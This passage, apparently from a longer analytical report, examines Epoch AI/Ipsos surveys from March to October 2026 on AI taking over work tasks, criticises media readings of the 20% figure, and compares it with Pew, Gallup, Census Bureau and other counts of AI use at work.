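The survey does not support the claim that AI is not eliminating jobs. Metodo Viral presents it as reassuring that the affected workers are "still employed", but the survey put the question only to people with jobs, so it would have produced much the same answers if AI were eliminating jobs. In one imaginary group of 1,000 employed AI users, 200 hand over tasks to AI and everyone keeps their job. In a second group of 1,000, 250 hand over tasks, and employers then dismiss 63 of them. A pollster who interviews only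 those still employed would find that 200 out of 1,000 had handed over tasks in the first group and 187 out of 937 in the second, which is about 20% in both cases.

The survey also missed any hires that employers never made, and Ipsos asked nothing about headcount, vacancies or the formal content of job descriptions.

It is also unsurprising that the changes appear "at the task level", since both questions were about tasks or parts of a job. Respondents had no way to report that AI had transformed their whole role.

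The outlets did not say that jobs are safe. HRreview ended with Goldman Sachs' forecasts of displacement in some sectors, and McCann thought automation might spread to more valuable work. Both also wrote that automation was outpacing the creation of new tasks. Miailhe had said that it "seems to be", while McCann wrote that the data "shows" AI is replacing elements of work faster than it creates new ones. The two main readings therefore appear in the same articles. They are compatible, since AI could be taking over tasks quickly without yet eliminating many jobs, but one survey cannot establish how quickly AI is taking over tasks or that jobs are not being lost.

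### One or two quick tasks

HRreview and McCann supported the calmer reading by saying that most employees completed only one or two tasks with AI even on their busiest day. The 62% figure behind this claim covers all AI users, not just employed ones. Allwork.Space correctly described the group as "those who used AI".

Among employed AI users, the share who did no more than one or two quick tasks on their heaviest day could be as low as about 45% or as high as 89%, so it is uncertain whether most of them used AI this little. But most workers overall used AI lightly or not at all. About 560 of the estimated 1,280 workers in the sample had not used it that week, and at least 327 others had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their heaviest day. Together they make up at least about 69% of all workers.

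The two articles also describe the tasks as short, routine ones, such as drafting, summarizing and generating ideas. Separately from how much people used AI, Ipsos asked whether they had ever tried these uses for any purpose. Among AI users, 59% had tried it for writing or editing text and 53% for brainstorming, but only 41% had used it to summarize or analyze a long document. The brainstorming figure would include someone who had once asked AI for birthday party ideas.

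Even if most employees used AI lightly, this would be weak evidence that their jobs are secure. A single quick request may replace hours of work, such as writing a summary that used to take an afternoon.

### Wilkins' definitions and doubts

Wilkins compared the 20% with the 15% and concluded that displacement was outpacing augmentation. He defined displacement as AI leaving less work available for people, and augmentation as people becoming more productive because they have AI tools. Epoch AI's terms, task automation and task augmentation, are narrower, and neither measures how much work is available or how productive people are.

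Because the definitions differ, the same person can count as a case of replacement in the survey and of augmentation for Wilkins. An analyst who lets AI write first drafts and now finishes twice as many reports has had a task replaced, so she is part of the 20%. By Wilkins' definition she is a case of augmentation, because AI has made her more productive. If there is enough demand for the extra reports, people have no less work to do. His conclusion therefore does not follow from the figures, even for the respondents.

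The second half of his article is more skeptical. Wilkins argued that whether AI completes tasks as productively as people do matters more than how common it is at work, a point most of the coverage missed. He doubted that AI is as productive. He cited Amazon, where he said the drive to replace workers was slowing productivity, and the payments company Klarna, which had to hire people again after trying to do without them. Ipsos did not ask about quality, so the results don't show any time workers spend correcting AI's output.

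His examples are about employers replacing staff, whereas the survey was about workers who had stopped doing part of their job themselves. A worker can choose the tasks AI does well, keep the rest and check the output, which is harder for a company that has dismissed a whole team. The examples therefore cast more doubt on the idea that task replacement will quickly lead to job displacement than on the 20% figure itself. They also cover only companies' use of AI up to April 2026, and AI has improved considerably since. And an employer may replace a person with AI that does somewhat worse work if it costs much less.

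### Personal accounts at work

For HRreview and McCann, the most practical result was that half of employed respondents who used AI for work relied only on their own subscriptions or free access. HRreview concluded that individual employees were driving adoption "without clear policies or oversight", and McCann concluded that much of it was happening outside formal governance structures. The concern is that staff may put confidential information into services their employer does not control, or use AI's answers in their work without anyone checking them.

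The articles understated the finding in one respect. Another 11% used both employer-provided and personal services, so about 61% used AI outside their employer's tools for at least some of their work. The survey did not ask this question of people who used AI mostly for personal purposes. Those who also used it a little for work probably relied on personal accounts even more, so including them would raise the share further. With only 373 respondents, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

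But the question covered how respondents' AI tools were paid for and provided, not whether employers allowed them. An employer may let staff use a free chatbot while strictly limiting what they enter into it. McCann contrasted personal tools with "employer-approved platforms", although the survey did not measure approval. If the sample included self-employed people, as Epoch AI's July survey did, some of those paying for their own tools had no employer to supervise them. Free access could also include AI features in ordinary products, such as summaries above search results, which few companies would consider a breach of policy.

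The survey contains only indirect evidence on data security. According to Ipsos, 41% of all AI users had at some point uploaded a file, image or document for AI to analyze, but this figure doesn't show whether the files belonged to an employer or which account they used.

Both articles also said that people with employer-provided subscriptions used AI more regularly for work, and suggested that employers could increase regular use by paying for tools. The 76% behind this claim measures the balance between people's work and personal use, not how regularly they used AI. Someone whose only use that week was opening the company's chatbot once for work would count toward it.

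## July to November 2026: Epoch AI's later polls

On 6 August, Epoch AI reported that 20% of employed adults in a new survey said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. "One in five workers" is the right description of this result. The percentage is the same as in March, but it comes from a different question and a different group of people.

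### Ten tasks

Ipsos conducted the interviews from 10 to 19 July, using the same panel as in March. It screened 1,747 adults and kept the 1,106 who had a job, whether or not they used AI. It later removed three for poor data quality, which left 1,103.

Ipsos weighted the July answers by much the same demographic characteristics as in March, but not by 2024 vote or party identification. It did not weight by occupation in either survey. This matters more for July because the questions were about office work, so a sample with too many office workers would have made the figure too high. Ipsos gives a margin of error of 3 points, but for a share of 20% it is about 2.4 points.

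The ten tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the work they involve. Epoch AI selected them by employment share to reflect common knowledge work. They include analyzing data, reading work documents, maintaining records, and designing computer systems or software. For each task, the survey covered whether respondents used AI for it, how much of it AI did, whether AI now handled work they had previously delegated to someone else, whether it saved time, and how much they edited the output.

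Respondents most often reported that AI had taken over data analysis (7.1%, or about 78 people). The share was 5.7% (about 63 people) for reading work documents and 5.3% (about 58 people) for maintaining records. The total reaches 20% because it counts everyone who answered yes for at least one of the ten tasks.

Asking about ten tasks also gives people ten chances to say yes by mistake. If 1% of respondents made that mistake on each task, and it was a different 1% each time, up to half of the 20% could be errors. The real effect is probably much smaller, since careless answers tend to come from the same few people. The list could also have made the total too low, because tasks outside the ten did not count.

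### Why the two figures match

| | March | July |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does an AI service now do parts of your job that you used to do yourself? | Does AI now do all or nearly all of a task that you or your team used to hand to a coworker or contractor? |
| Base | 719 employed people who had used AI in the past week | 1,103 employed people, including those who do not use AI |
| Meaning of the 20% | AI took over some of the respondent's own work | AI took over a task that someone else used to do |
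| Share of all workers | About 11% (estimate) | 20% |

The match is a coincidence. An office manager who lets AI write the weekly report she used to write herself would have answered yes in March, but no in July if nobody else had ever written it for her. A lawyer who used to send contracts to a junior colleague for a first reading, and now gives them to AI, would have answered no in March and yes in July. Either percentage could therefore rise or fall without the other changing.

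The March and July results therefore don't establish that task replacement held steady at 20%, or that it nearly doubled from 11% of all workers to 20%. AI use grew over these months, which may have raised the July figure, but the differences between the questions would produce a gap on their own. The July question also covered the respondent's team, and it listed specific tasks, which reminds people of things that a general question does not. On the other hand, the July question was stricter, since AI had to do all or nearly all of the task and not just "parts" of a job.

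It would help to know whether the people who said yes in March and July did similar kinds of work. This became harder to check on 14 August, when Epoch AI removed respondents' industry and occupation from the March survey's downloadable individual data.

The two surveys would even classify some changes in work in opposite ways. The marketing manager who has AI analyze sales figures instead of sending them to an analyst could have reported a new task in March, but in July she could have reported that AI had taken over a coworker's task. Such cases may be fairly common, since data analysis topped the July list of delegated work that AI now does.

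The headline of the August report says that one in five workers "now delegates tasks to AI instead of other humans". The share is correct, but some of these workers may not have delegated anything themselves, because a yes could refer to what their team had done. The only March finding the report mentions is that 51% of employed AI users used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes. It omits the 20% figure from March, so readers who remembered the April headlines could easily have thought the August figure confirmed them. The Ipsos announcement of the same day lists delegation among the survey's topics but gives no result for it.

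### The demand for other people's work

The July question comes closer than the March one to measuring labor demand, the amount of work that employers want to pay people for. A worker who uses AI for one of their own tasks keeps the job and has some time left over, without necessarily affecting anyone else, but using AI for a task that used to go to a colleague or contractor leaves that person with less to do.

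How much this matters depends on whether that person was a contractor or a coworker. A freelance translator who no longer receives a company's brochures loses the fee at once. A salaried colleague who no longer compiles the monthly figures is paid the same and may be glad to lose the task. If enough such tasks disappear, the employer may not replace her when she leaves, but losing a single task is unlikely to have that effect. Epoch AI does not report separate figures for coworkers and contractors.

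The amount of work involved is also unknown. With US employment at roughly 160 million, 20% is about 32 million people. If each of them had in mind a task that used to take someone else an hour a week, the tasks would add up to the work of about 800,000 full-time employees, or half a percent of employment. The total would be 4 million if the average were five hours a week, and fewer than 200,000 if it were one hour a month.

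Even these invented totals count some work more than once. If a team of eight replaces a contractor with AI, all eight can truthfully say that AI has taken over a task their team used to delegate, so one contractor's loss appears in the survey as a change for eight workers. The share of workers reporting such a change may therefore be much larger than the share who have lost work because of it.

Ipsos would have had to interview the contractors and coworkers who lost work to measure those losses. Some of them were probably still employed and could have been in the sample, but the survey covered tasks that respondents had stopped handing over, not tasks they had stopped receiving. As in March, the base excluded anyone who had lost all their work and had not found a new job. The July report also has no counterpart to the March question about new tasks, so it has no data on new tasks that might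 offset the work other people lost.

### How much of the work AI did

Some workers used AI for each of the ten tasks. Among people whose jobs include designing computer systems or software, 57% used it for that work. The share was 46% for data analysis, 39% for reading work documents and 25%, the lowest, for maintaining records. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a separate national survey. It calls the pattern "widespread but shallow" because workers use AI for many tasks, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them have adopted it.

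AI usually did only part of the task. It did all or nearly all of the task for 10% of workers in software design and for less than 7% in each of the other nine tasks. So even among software designers who used AI, fewer than one in five used it for all or nearly all of the work.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 7.1% for data analysis. AI did most or all of the data analysis for fewer than 7% of the people who analyze data at work. Not everyone analyzes data at work, so this group must be smaller than 7% of all respondents. Yet 7.1% of all respondents said that AI now did all or nearly all of some data analysis that they or their team used to delegate. The delegated task may have been a small part of a larger activity. For example, an engineer might have AI clean up measurements that an assistant used to clean up, and still do the rest of the analysis herself. Some respondents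 may also have answered for their team, or have read "all or nearly all" loosely. In each case, the 20% would represent less work than "all or nearly all" suggests.

Epoch AI also reports that tasks took less time than before in 37% of cases where AI did part of the work and in 53% of cases where it did most or all of it. These are shares of tasks, not workers, so a person who uses AI for six tasks counts six times. Because AI usually does only part of a task, workers probably reported saving time on around 40% of all AI-assisted tasks.

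The difference between 37% and 53% does not prove that handing more of a task to AI saves more time. Epoch AI suggests the difference could also arise because people leave more to AI when they are in a hurry, or because AI does most of the work on the tasks it handles well.

About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, and the share was similar whether AI did part of the task or most of it. Using AI may have slowed people down, or they may have used it to do more of the task or to do it better. Some may also have taken on work they used to give to other people, as the main result suggests. For example, a manager who used to send a data analysis to a contractor and now does it herself with AI spends more time on it than before, but the company no longer pays the contractor. A task that takes the respondent longer can therefore still mean less work for people overall, so the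 figures on time savings are a poor guide to the effect on jobs.

The editing results give some indication of how much workers corrected AI output, which the March survey did not show. In July, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor revisions, including 6% with no changes at all. They revised 27% more extensively and largely reworked or redid 5%. Workers therefore altered roughly nine in ten outputs at least slightly, so they were still reading most of what AI produced.

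Epoch AI points out that light editing does not prove good quality. A worker may leave a text alone because it is good or because she has no time to check it. Editing was also not consistently related to time savings, although one might expect the outputs that need the least correction to save the most time.

### Epoch AI's conclusion

Epoch AI concludes from the results that tasks are "being reallocated between people and AI", and that AI is not automating jobs wholesale. The Washington Informer and others gave a similar, calmer reading of the March survey in April, but the July survey provides better evidence for it. In March, respondents could say only that AI did parts of their job, whereas in July they also described how much of each task it did, and usually answered "part of it". Since a job consists of many tasks, and AI rarely did the whole of even one, it is very unlikely that AI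 had taken over respondents' whole jobs.

The survey is much weaker evidence about jobs that no longer exist, because it again covered only people who had a job. Employers can also cut jobs without fully automating any of them, by spreading the remaining tasks over fewer people. So the data support the conclusion about the jobs people had in July 2026, but they do not show that AI had left the number of jobs unchanged.

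The phrase "between people and AI" also suggests movement in both directions, but the August report measures only movement from people to AI. The 20% does not include any work that may have moved the other way, for example if employers now pay people to check what AI produces.

### Near-daily use

People also began to use AI more often. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* compares two Epoch AI/Ipsos polls and finds that the share of adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. The 19% appears to come from a different poll than the one described above. Ipsos calls the poll described above its "August 2026 poll", after the month of publication, but the interviews took place in July and the questions went only to people with jobs.

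In the March topline, Ipsos reports that 16% of AI users used AI nearly every day. AI users were about half of the sample, so this equals about 8% of all adults. A reader who compared the 16% with the August figure of 19% would wrongly conclude that near-daily use had hardly changed.

A rise of 11 points is far too large to be sampling error. Even with only 500 respondents in August, the margin of error for a share of 19% would have been about 3.4 points. Both shares depend on respondents' memory of how often they used AI. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, the institute also has records of actual use, which it built from the metadata of 8.3 million ChatGPT messages. The records cover 5,000 panelists of the polling company YouGov, but Epoch AI lists the data as ending in December 2025, so they cannot confirm a rise that began in March.

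Lower prices may have contributed to the growth. Stewart reports an estimate by two of the institute's researchers that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell by about 47% per quarter over the past three years. Many people use AI for free or pay a fixed monthly fee, so they would get a better service rather than a lower bill.

More frequent use probably means that more workers had given some of their work to AI by August than in March. It is impossible to say how many more, because the frequency figures include personal use. Near-daily users include people who ask a chatbot for recipes every evening, but not people who use AI only once a week for work, such as preparing the payroll.

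### The October tracker

Ipsos interviewed 2,015 adults from 9 to 11 October for the first wave of the new monthly poll, and Epoch AI published the results on 5 November. Three changes to the questions limit comparisons with the earlier polls.

The change to the scale for the number of days matters most for the trend in near-daily use. The scale now stops at "5 or more days", so its top category includes people who use AI every working day but not on weekends. The 8% and 19% figures, which required at least six days of use, did not include them. The October share for five or more days will therefore be higher than a six-day figure would have been, and comparing it with the 19% would exaggerate the growth since August.

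The questions also refer to the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". This probably makes little difference, though on a Friday some people may take "the past week" to mean the days since Monday. Ipsos now asks one overall question about who paid for the AI services people use for work, instead of asking about each service separately. This makes it difficult to tell whether the share of workers who rely on personal or free accounts, which was half in March, has changed.

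At the start of the October survey, Ipsos told respondents that "work" meant anything they did to earn money, including freelance jobs and informal businesses. But the questions for employed people went only to those whose panel profile listed full-time or part-time work. Someone who earned a little from informal jobs but whose profile listed no work would not have received them.

Ipsos asked some of the October questions only of employed people who had used AI in the past seven days, nearly the same restriction as for the March question on task replacement. Epoch AI's documentation does not indicate whether the March question was one of these October questions, and it contains no new figure for task replacement. If the tracker includes the question, Epoch AI could report the answer as a share of everyone with a job, because the October data identify employed respondents whether or not they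 use AI.

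## 2025 to 2026: other counts of AI use at work

Several other organizations measure how many Americans use AI at work. Their results for 2026 range from about one worker in eight to more than six in ten, mainly because the organizations asked different questions. Someone who used a chatbot for work only once, months ago, counts as a user in some of these surveys but not in others. The results can be used to check how many people in the March sample used AI for work, but none of the surveys repeats the March question about task replacement.

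### Surveys from September 2025 to August 2026

The Pew Research Center finding that Epoch AI cited in April comes from *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* (2025), which reports an exact figure of 21%, up from 16% a year earlier. Pew surveyed its randomly recruited panel on 2–8 September 2025, including 5,010 workers who had one job or a main job.

The headline is less precise than the question. Pew asked workers "how much of your work is done with AI?", according to the questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025). The 21% are those who answered "some", "most" or "all". Another 27% answered "not much", and most of them presumably used AI a little. Including them, 48% of workers did at least a bit of their work with AI. The Pew figure was therefore weaker evidence against NBC's claim than it seemed. For the claim to be true, only about two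 in five of the 48% would have had to hand over part of their job, rather than nearly all of the 21%.

Gallup has the longest series with large samples. Each quarter it asks employees from its own randomly recruited panel how often they use AI in their role. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 45% of 23,068 employees used AI at least a few times a year, 23% at least a few times a week and 10% daily. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) gives shares of 50%, 28% and 13% for February 2026, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 53%, 32% and 16% for August 2026.

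Pew asked a different question on 17–23 February 2026, about two weeks before the Epoch AI survey. It first asked adults whether they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, then asked the chatbot users with a job whether they ever use one for tasks at work, and 63% said they did. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) puts the share among all 3,038 workers at 38%. Reporting the 63% as a share of all workers would therefore overstate chatbot use at work by two-thirds.

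In March, the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI on the job for any of 11 tasks, such as writing instructions, generating ideas or coding. The bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% had. Of those, 24% had used AI every day in the last week, 46% on at least one day but not every day, and 30% not at all. Multiplying the shares implies that 38.5% of all workers used AI for work in the last week and about 13% used it every day.

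YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), based on interviews with 1,082 adult citizens on 1–5 April, found that 29% had ever used AI to help with work-related tasks. YouGov showed each person a random 15 of 23 possible uses, so only about 700 people answered this item, including retired people and others without a job. If only workers said yes, and 59% of adults were working, as in Pew's February survey, then about 49% of workers had used AI for work. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some people without a job may have used AI for work in the past.

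The Real-Time Population Survey, run by academic economists, has tracked the US labor market since 2020. Since August 2024 it has included the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Generative AI creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The quarterly series in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) starts at 33% of workers aged 18 to 64 and reaches 45% in the second quarter of 2026. The interviews for that quarter took place in May.

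From 11 to 16 June, Ipsos surveyed the US workforce for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, using the same panel as for the Epoch AI survey. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) has answers from 1,309 employed people aged 18 to 75. Of these, 8% used AI at work multiple times a day, 9% daily, 12% a few times a week, 10% a few times a month, 23% rarely and 36% never.

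Two further studies came out in the fall. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a Northeastern University summer survey of 38,375 adults and found that 45% of workers use AI for work at least once a month. Gallup conducted a two-year study with the education and employment nonprofit Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees in this study use AI at least weekly and 54% have not used it at work. Both percentages are closer to Gallup's quarterly figures from the winter than to those from August, so the interviews may have taken place several months before publication.

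| Period of use | Survey | Interviews | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Workers | About 13% (calculated) |
| Daily | Ipsos for Groundwork | June 2026 | Employed people aged 18–75 | 17% |
| Daily | Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | Gallup, from Kemp | February 2026 | Employees | 28% |
| A few times a week or more | Ipsos for Groundwork | June 2026 | Employed people aged 18–75 | 29% |
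| A few times a week or more | Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | 32% |
| At least weekly | Gallup and Jobs for the Future, from Chalfant | Published October 2026 | Employees | 28% |
| At least once in the past week | U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Workers | 38.5% (calculated) |
| At least once in the past week, and at least as much for work as for personal purposes | Ipsos for Epoch AI | March 2026 | Workers | About 29% (estimate) |
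| A few times a month or more | Ipsos for Groundwork | June 2026 | Employed people aged 18–75 | 39% |
| At least once a month | Lazer and colleagues | Summer 2026 | Workers, including gig workers | 45% |
| A few times a year or more | Gallup, from Kemp | August 2025 | Employees | 45% |
| A few times a year or more | Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | 53% |
| No stated period, at least some work done with AI | Pew Research Center | September 2025 | Workers with one job or a main job | 21% |
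| No stated period, chatbots | Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Workers | 38% |
| No stated period, generative AI | Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | Workers aged 18–64 | 45% |
| Ever, for any of 11 tasks | U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Workers | 55% |
| Ever, for work-related tasks | YouGov | April 2026 | All adult citizens | 29% |
| At all, including rarely | Ipsos for Groundwork | June 2026 | Employed people aged 18–75 | 62% |

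### Why the counts differ

The period of use makes the biggest difference to these counts. The Groundwork survey shows this best, because the same people answered one question at one time. Depending on the period counted, 17%, 29%, 39% or 62% of them use AI at work, so a newspaper could truthfully report that most workers use AI or that fewer than one in five do.

The surveys also define AI differently. Four of them took place in February and March 2026, so growth over time can hardly explain the differences between their results. Pew asked about chatbots and found 38%, the Real-Time Population Survey asked about all generative AI and found 43%, and Gallup asked about AI in general and found 50%. The Census Bureau, whose examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition, found 55%. A warehouse worker who receives instructions through a voice-recognition headset could therefore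 have answered yes to the Census Bureau and no to Pew. The Census Bureau also listed specific tasks, which reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Bick and colleagues regard their own figures as a lower bound, since people may not notice AI built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions.

The base of each percentage matters as much here as in the coverage of the March survey. YouGov's 29% is a share of all adults, while Groundwork's 29% is a share of employed people who use AI at work at least a few times a week, so the two figures are not comparable. The definition of "workers" also varies. Gallup surveys people who work for organizations, which leaves out many of the self-employed, whereas Lazer and colleagues include gig and contract workers. The Real-Time Population Survey excludes people over 64.

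The Census Bureau also asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of workers who do. For example, if 90 firms have five employees each, ten firms have 500 each, and only the ten large firms use AI, then 10% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. If a third of their employees use AI, about 31% of all workers do. A manager answering for a firm may also be unaware of some use, since half of the employed people who used AI for work in March relied on personal accounts or free access.

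Surveys of volunteers might find more AI use than surveys of random panels, because volunteers tend to be early adopters. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and the Real-Time Population Survey recruits volunteers through the survey company Qualtrics, whose panel has about 15 million members. The Real-Time Population Survey's researchers pay $5.50 for each completed survey, and respondents receive between 30% and 50% of that.

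The evidence for such an effect is weak here. The Real-Time Population Survey's 43% in February falls between the 38% and 50% that Pew and Gallup obtained from random panels in the same month. Bick and colleagues weight their sample by employment and occupation as well as demographics, which removes some of the possible bias. They also report that their results on ChatGPT use closely match those of other surveys, including one that recruits people by randomly sampling addresses.

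YouGov found that 39% of adult citizens used AI tools at least weekly, whether for work or not, while about half of the adults in the March survey had used an AI service in the past week. Ipsos named the services one by one and included people who had only seen an AI summary in their search results. Many of those people might well have told YouGov that they never use AI tools. Question wording apparently mattered more than how the companies recruited their panels.

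AI use grew in all the repeated surveys, but how fast depends on how often someone must use AI to be counted. In Gallup's series, the share of employees who use AI at least a few times a year rose by less than a fifth between August 2025 and August 2026, while the share who use it daily rose by more than half. Small quarterly changes mean little in the smaller surveys. For example, the rate of AI use in the Real-Time Population Survey fell from 33% to 31% in late 2024, but with roughly 3,500 workers per wave, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

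Epoch AI's polls recorded a surge in near-daily AI use among all adults between March and August 2026. In Gallup's series, daily use at work rose only from 13% to 16% of employees between February and August. Much of the surge may therefore have been personal use.

### A comparable figure from the March survey

The March survey has no published adoption rate for all workers, but the rate can be estimated at about 29%. In the sample, 373 of an estimated 1,280 workers used AI for work.

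The number of workers is an estimate based on the July survey, in which 63% of adults were employed. Pew Research Center's February survey found that 59% of adults were working for pay. Using Pew's share would change the results only slightly. The March sample would include about 1,190 workers, the adoption rate would be 31%, and the share of all workers reporting task replacement would be 12% instead of 11%.

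The 29% nearly matches the weekly rates from Gallup (28% in February) and Groundwork (29% in June), although those surveys counted a different group: people who use AI at work "a few times a week" or more. A worker who used AI for one report on Tuesday and not again that week would miss this threshold but could still be among the 373. However, the 373 exclude people who used AI mostly for personal purposes, even if they also used it at work several times that week. A nurse who plans meals with ChatGPT every evening and uses it for shift notes on three days would count for Gallup and Groundwork but not toward the 29%. The first difference raises the 29% relative to the other two rates, the second lowers it, and the two happen to cancel out.

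The 29% figure is probably a lower bound on the share of workers who used AI for their job at all that week, because it leaves out anyone who used AI mostly for personal purposes but also a little for work. Those left out probably include many of the roughly 43 people who reported task replacement but were not in the group of 373. Adding all 43 would raise the rate to about 32%.

The Census Bureau's figure for the same month, 38.5%, suggests that the true rate was higher still. To reach it, about 120 of the 346 employed AI users not counted as work users would have to have used AI for work at least once that week. That is about a third of them, which is plausible. The upper limit for March is 56%, which would require every employed AI user to have used it for work. Epoch AI asked a broader question in July and found that 469 of 1,103 workers, or 43%, had used AI at least partly for work in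 the past seven days (*Employer provided AI by occupation*, 2026).

The estimate could be too high only if the sample contained considerably more than 1,280 workers, or if respondents included activities that other surveys would not count as work use, such as reading an AI summary while searching for a supplier's address. Respondents may have included such activities, but these are unlikely to outweigh all the work use that the 29% leaves out.

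If 38.5% of workers used AI for their job in a given week in March, as the Census figure indicates, that would be about 490 people in the Ipsos sample. The roughly 144 who reported task replacement would be at most 29% of that group, so most people who used AI at work did not think it had taken over any part of their job.

### Widespread but shallow use

Adoption rates for the whole workforce don't show which work people use AI for. Bick and colleagues address this with data on individual tasks from the Real-Time Population Survey. Workers first typed in their job title, which the researchers matched to a detailed occupation. The workers then saw the ten most important tasks for that occupation, according to O*NET, and selected the ones they do, 4.7 on average. Finally, those who use generative AI at work marked the tasks it regularly helps them with. The adoption rate for a task is the share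 of people who use AI for it among all those who do it. The data cover about 13,900 workers in four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026.

Generative AI use was widespread in that it reached most kinds of work, but shallow in that few adoption rates were high. More than 20% of workers used it in about four out of five occupations and for about two out of five tasks. Adoption exceeded 70% in only about one in six occupations and for no task, and it exceeded 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks.

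The highest rates were among computer and information research scientists (87%), information security analysts (85%) and network administrators (82%). Animal caretakers had the lowest rate (5%), followed by receptionists (8%). The most common uses included reading documents for technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and analyzing data for trends (58%). No one in the sample used generative AI for driving trucks, collecting specimens from patients or arranging deliveries. These zeros are uncertain because Bick and colleagues included tasks with as few as 20 observations. If none of 20 people uses AI for a task, the true share could still be as high as about 14%.

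The share of workers in an occupation who use AI can exceed 80% even when no more than 70% use it for any single task, because colleagues use it for different tasks. Suppose a job consists of five tasks, 30% of workers use AI for each, and their choices are independent. The share who use it for at least one task is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In reality, people who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others, so the rates for individual tasks must be somewhat higher than 30% for an occupation to reach 83%.

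This matters for the economic effect of AI. In the simple model that Bick and colleagues use, the gain in productivity is

gain = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

where ωₜ is task t's share of all work, aₜ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and gₜ is how much more productive AI makes those who use it. If a task makes up 5% of all work, 40% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 50% more productive, the economy gains 1%. With universal adoption it would gain 2.5%, without any improvement in AI itself.

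Measures of AI exposure estimate something close to gₜ and are a poor substitute for the adoption rate. Depending on the measure, exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations. Clerical and administrative jobs tend to have high exposure but comparatively low adoption. Bick and colleagues suggest that some of these workers lack the technical skills to use AI, or that rules on confidential data prevent them from using it. Pew Research Center's September survey suggests a similar gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Among workers who had AI do some, little or none of their work, 52% said it could do at least "some" of it.

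AI companies also count work tasks by classifying people's conversations with their chatbots. But the companies usually don't know the user's occupation, so their classifiers tend to choose generic labels. According to Bick and colleagues, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data are classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists this task. Lawyers and researchers also edit, but as part of drafting a contract or writing up a study. Chat records also don't cover people who don't use AI, so they can't show that most workers doing a given task still do it without AI.

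### What shallow use implies for replaced tasks

Workers who answered yes to the March question were describing their own jobs, and many colleagues in the same occupation probably still do the same task themselves. If three of an office's ten insurance clerks let AI write their letters and each save four hours a week, the office saves 12 hours. That is less than a third of a full-time job, spread over three people, so the employer can hardly cut a position, and the task stays in everyone's job description. If all ten clerks did the same, they would save 40 hours, or one full-time job. Task replacement is therefore more likely to lead to job displacement when it is concentrated in an occupation, but Ipsos' topline has no results by occupation.

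The share of workers reporting a replaced task is also a poor measure of the share of work that AI has taken over. If each of the 11% of workers who reported task replacement had five tasks of equal size and handed one over completely, AI would have taken over about 2% of all work. The true share could be lower, because AI often does only part of a task, or higher, if some workers handed over several tasks, but it is likely to be far below 11%.

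The time that AI saves is also unevenly distributed. Lazer and colleagues found that a third of all workers use AI at least monthly and save at least an hour a week with it. The 9% who save eight hours or more account for more than half of all the hours saved. In the U.S. Census Bureau's survey, 30% of those who had used AI at work in the last week, or about 12% of all workers, estimated that they would have needed at least three more hours without it. Respondents in both surveys estimated the hours themselves, and saving time is not the same as replacing a task, since AI can speed up a task that the worker still does. Still, if the people who answered yes in March followed a similar pattern, a few would have handed over a large part of their job and most would have handed over very little.

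AI use also differs widely between groups of workers. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 54% of white-collar workers use AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Gallup found that 44% of technology employees used AI daily in August, compared with 8% to 17% of employees in seven of the ten industries it tracks. Jones's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (2026), which uses data from the study with Jobs for the Future, found that AI users were more likely to hold good jobs already. The rate of task replacement is therefore probably well above one in nine in some office occupations and close to zero in many manual ones.

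Shallow use can support either of the main readings of the survey. It fits the view that AI is changing jobs without eliminating them, because few employers can remove a task that most of their staff still do without AI. But it also leaves room for existing AI to replace much more work. Bick and colleagues find that people with more experience of generative AI use it for more tasks, and they suggest that learning to use it for one purpose makes the next one easier. If so, use will deepen with experience, and Miailhe's warning would look more reasonable than the spring 2026 adoption rates suggest. However, the average time work users spend with generative AI each week has stayed flat since late 2024. New users, who tend to use it less, may be keeping the average down, or experienced users may not have increased their use much.

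### Which surveys ask about replaced tasks

The adoption questions in these surveys don't distinguish between AI that helps with a task and AI that has taken it over. The Real-Time Population Survey asks which tasks generative AI regularly helps people perform, and YouGov also asked about help. An accountant who checks her own calculations with AI would give the same answer as one who now has AI do all of them.

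Pew's question about how much work "is done with AI" comes closer, because it measures the amount of work. Only 2% of workers answered "all" or "most". But "with AI" includes work that people do themselves with AI's help, and Pew did not ask whether they used to do it without AI.

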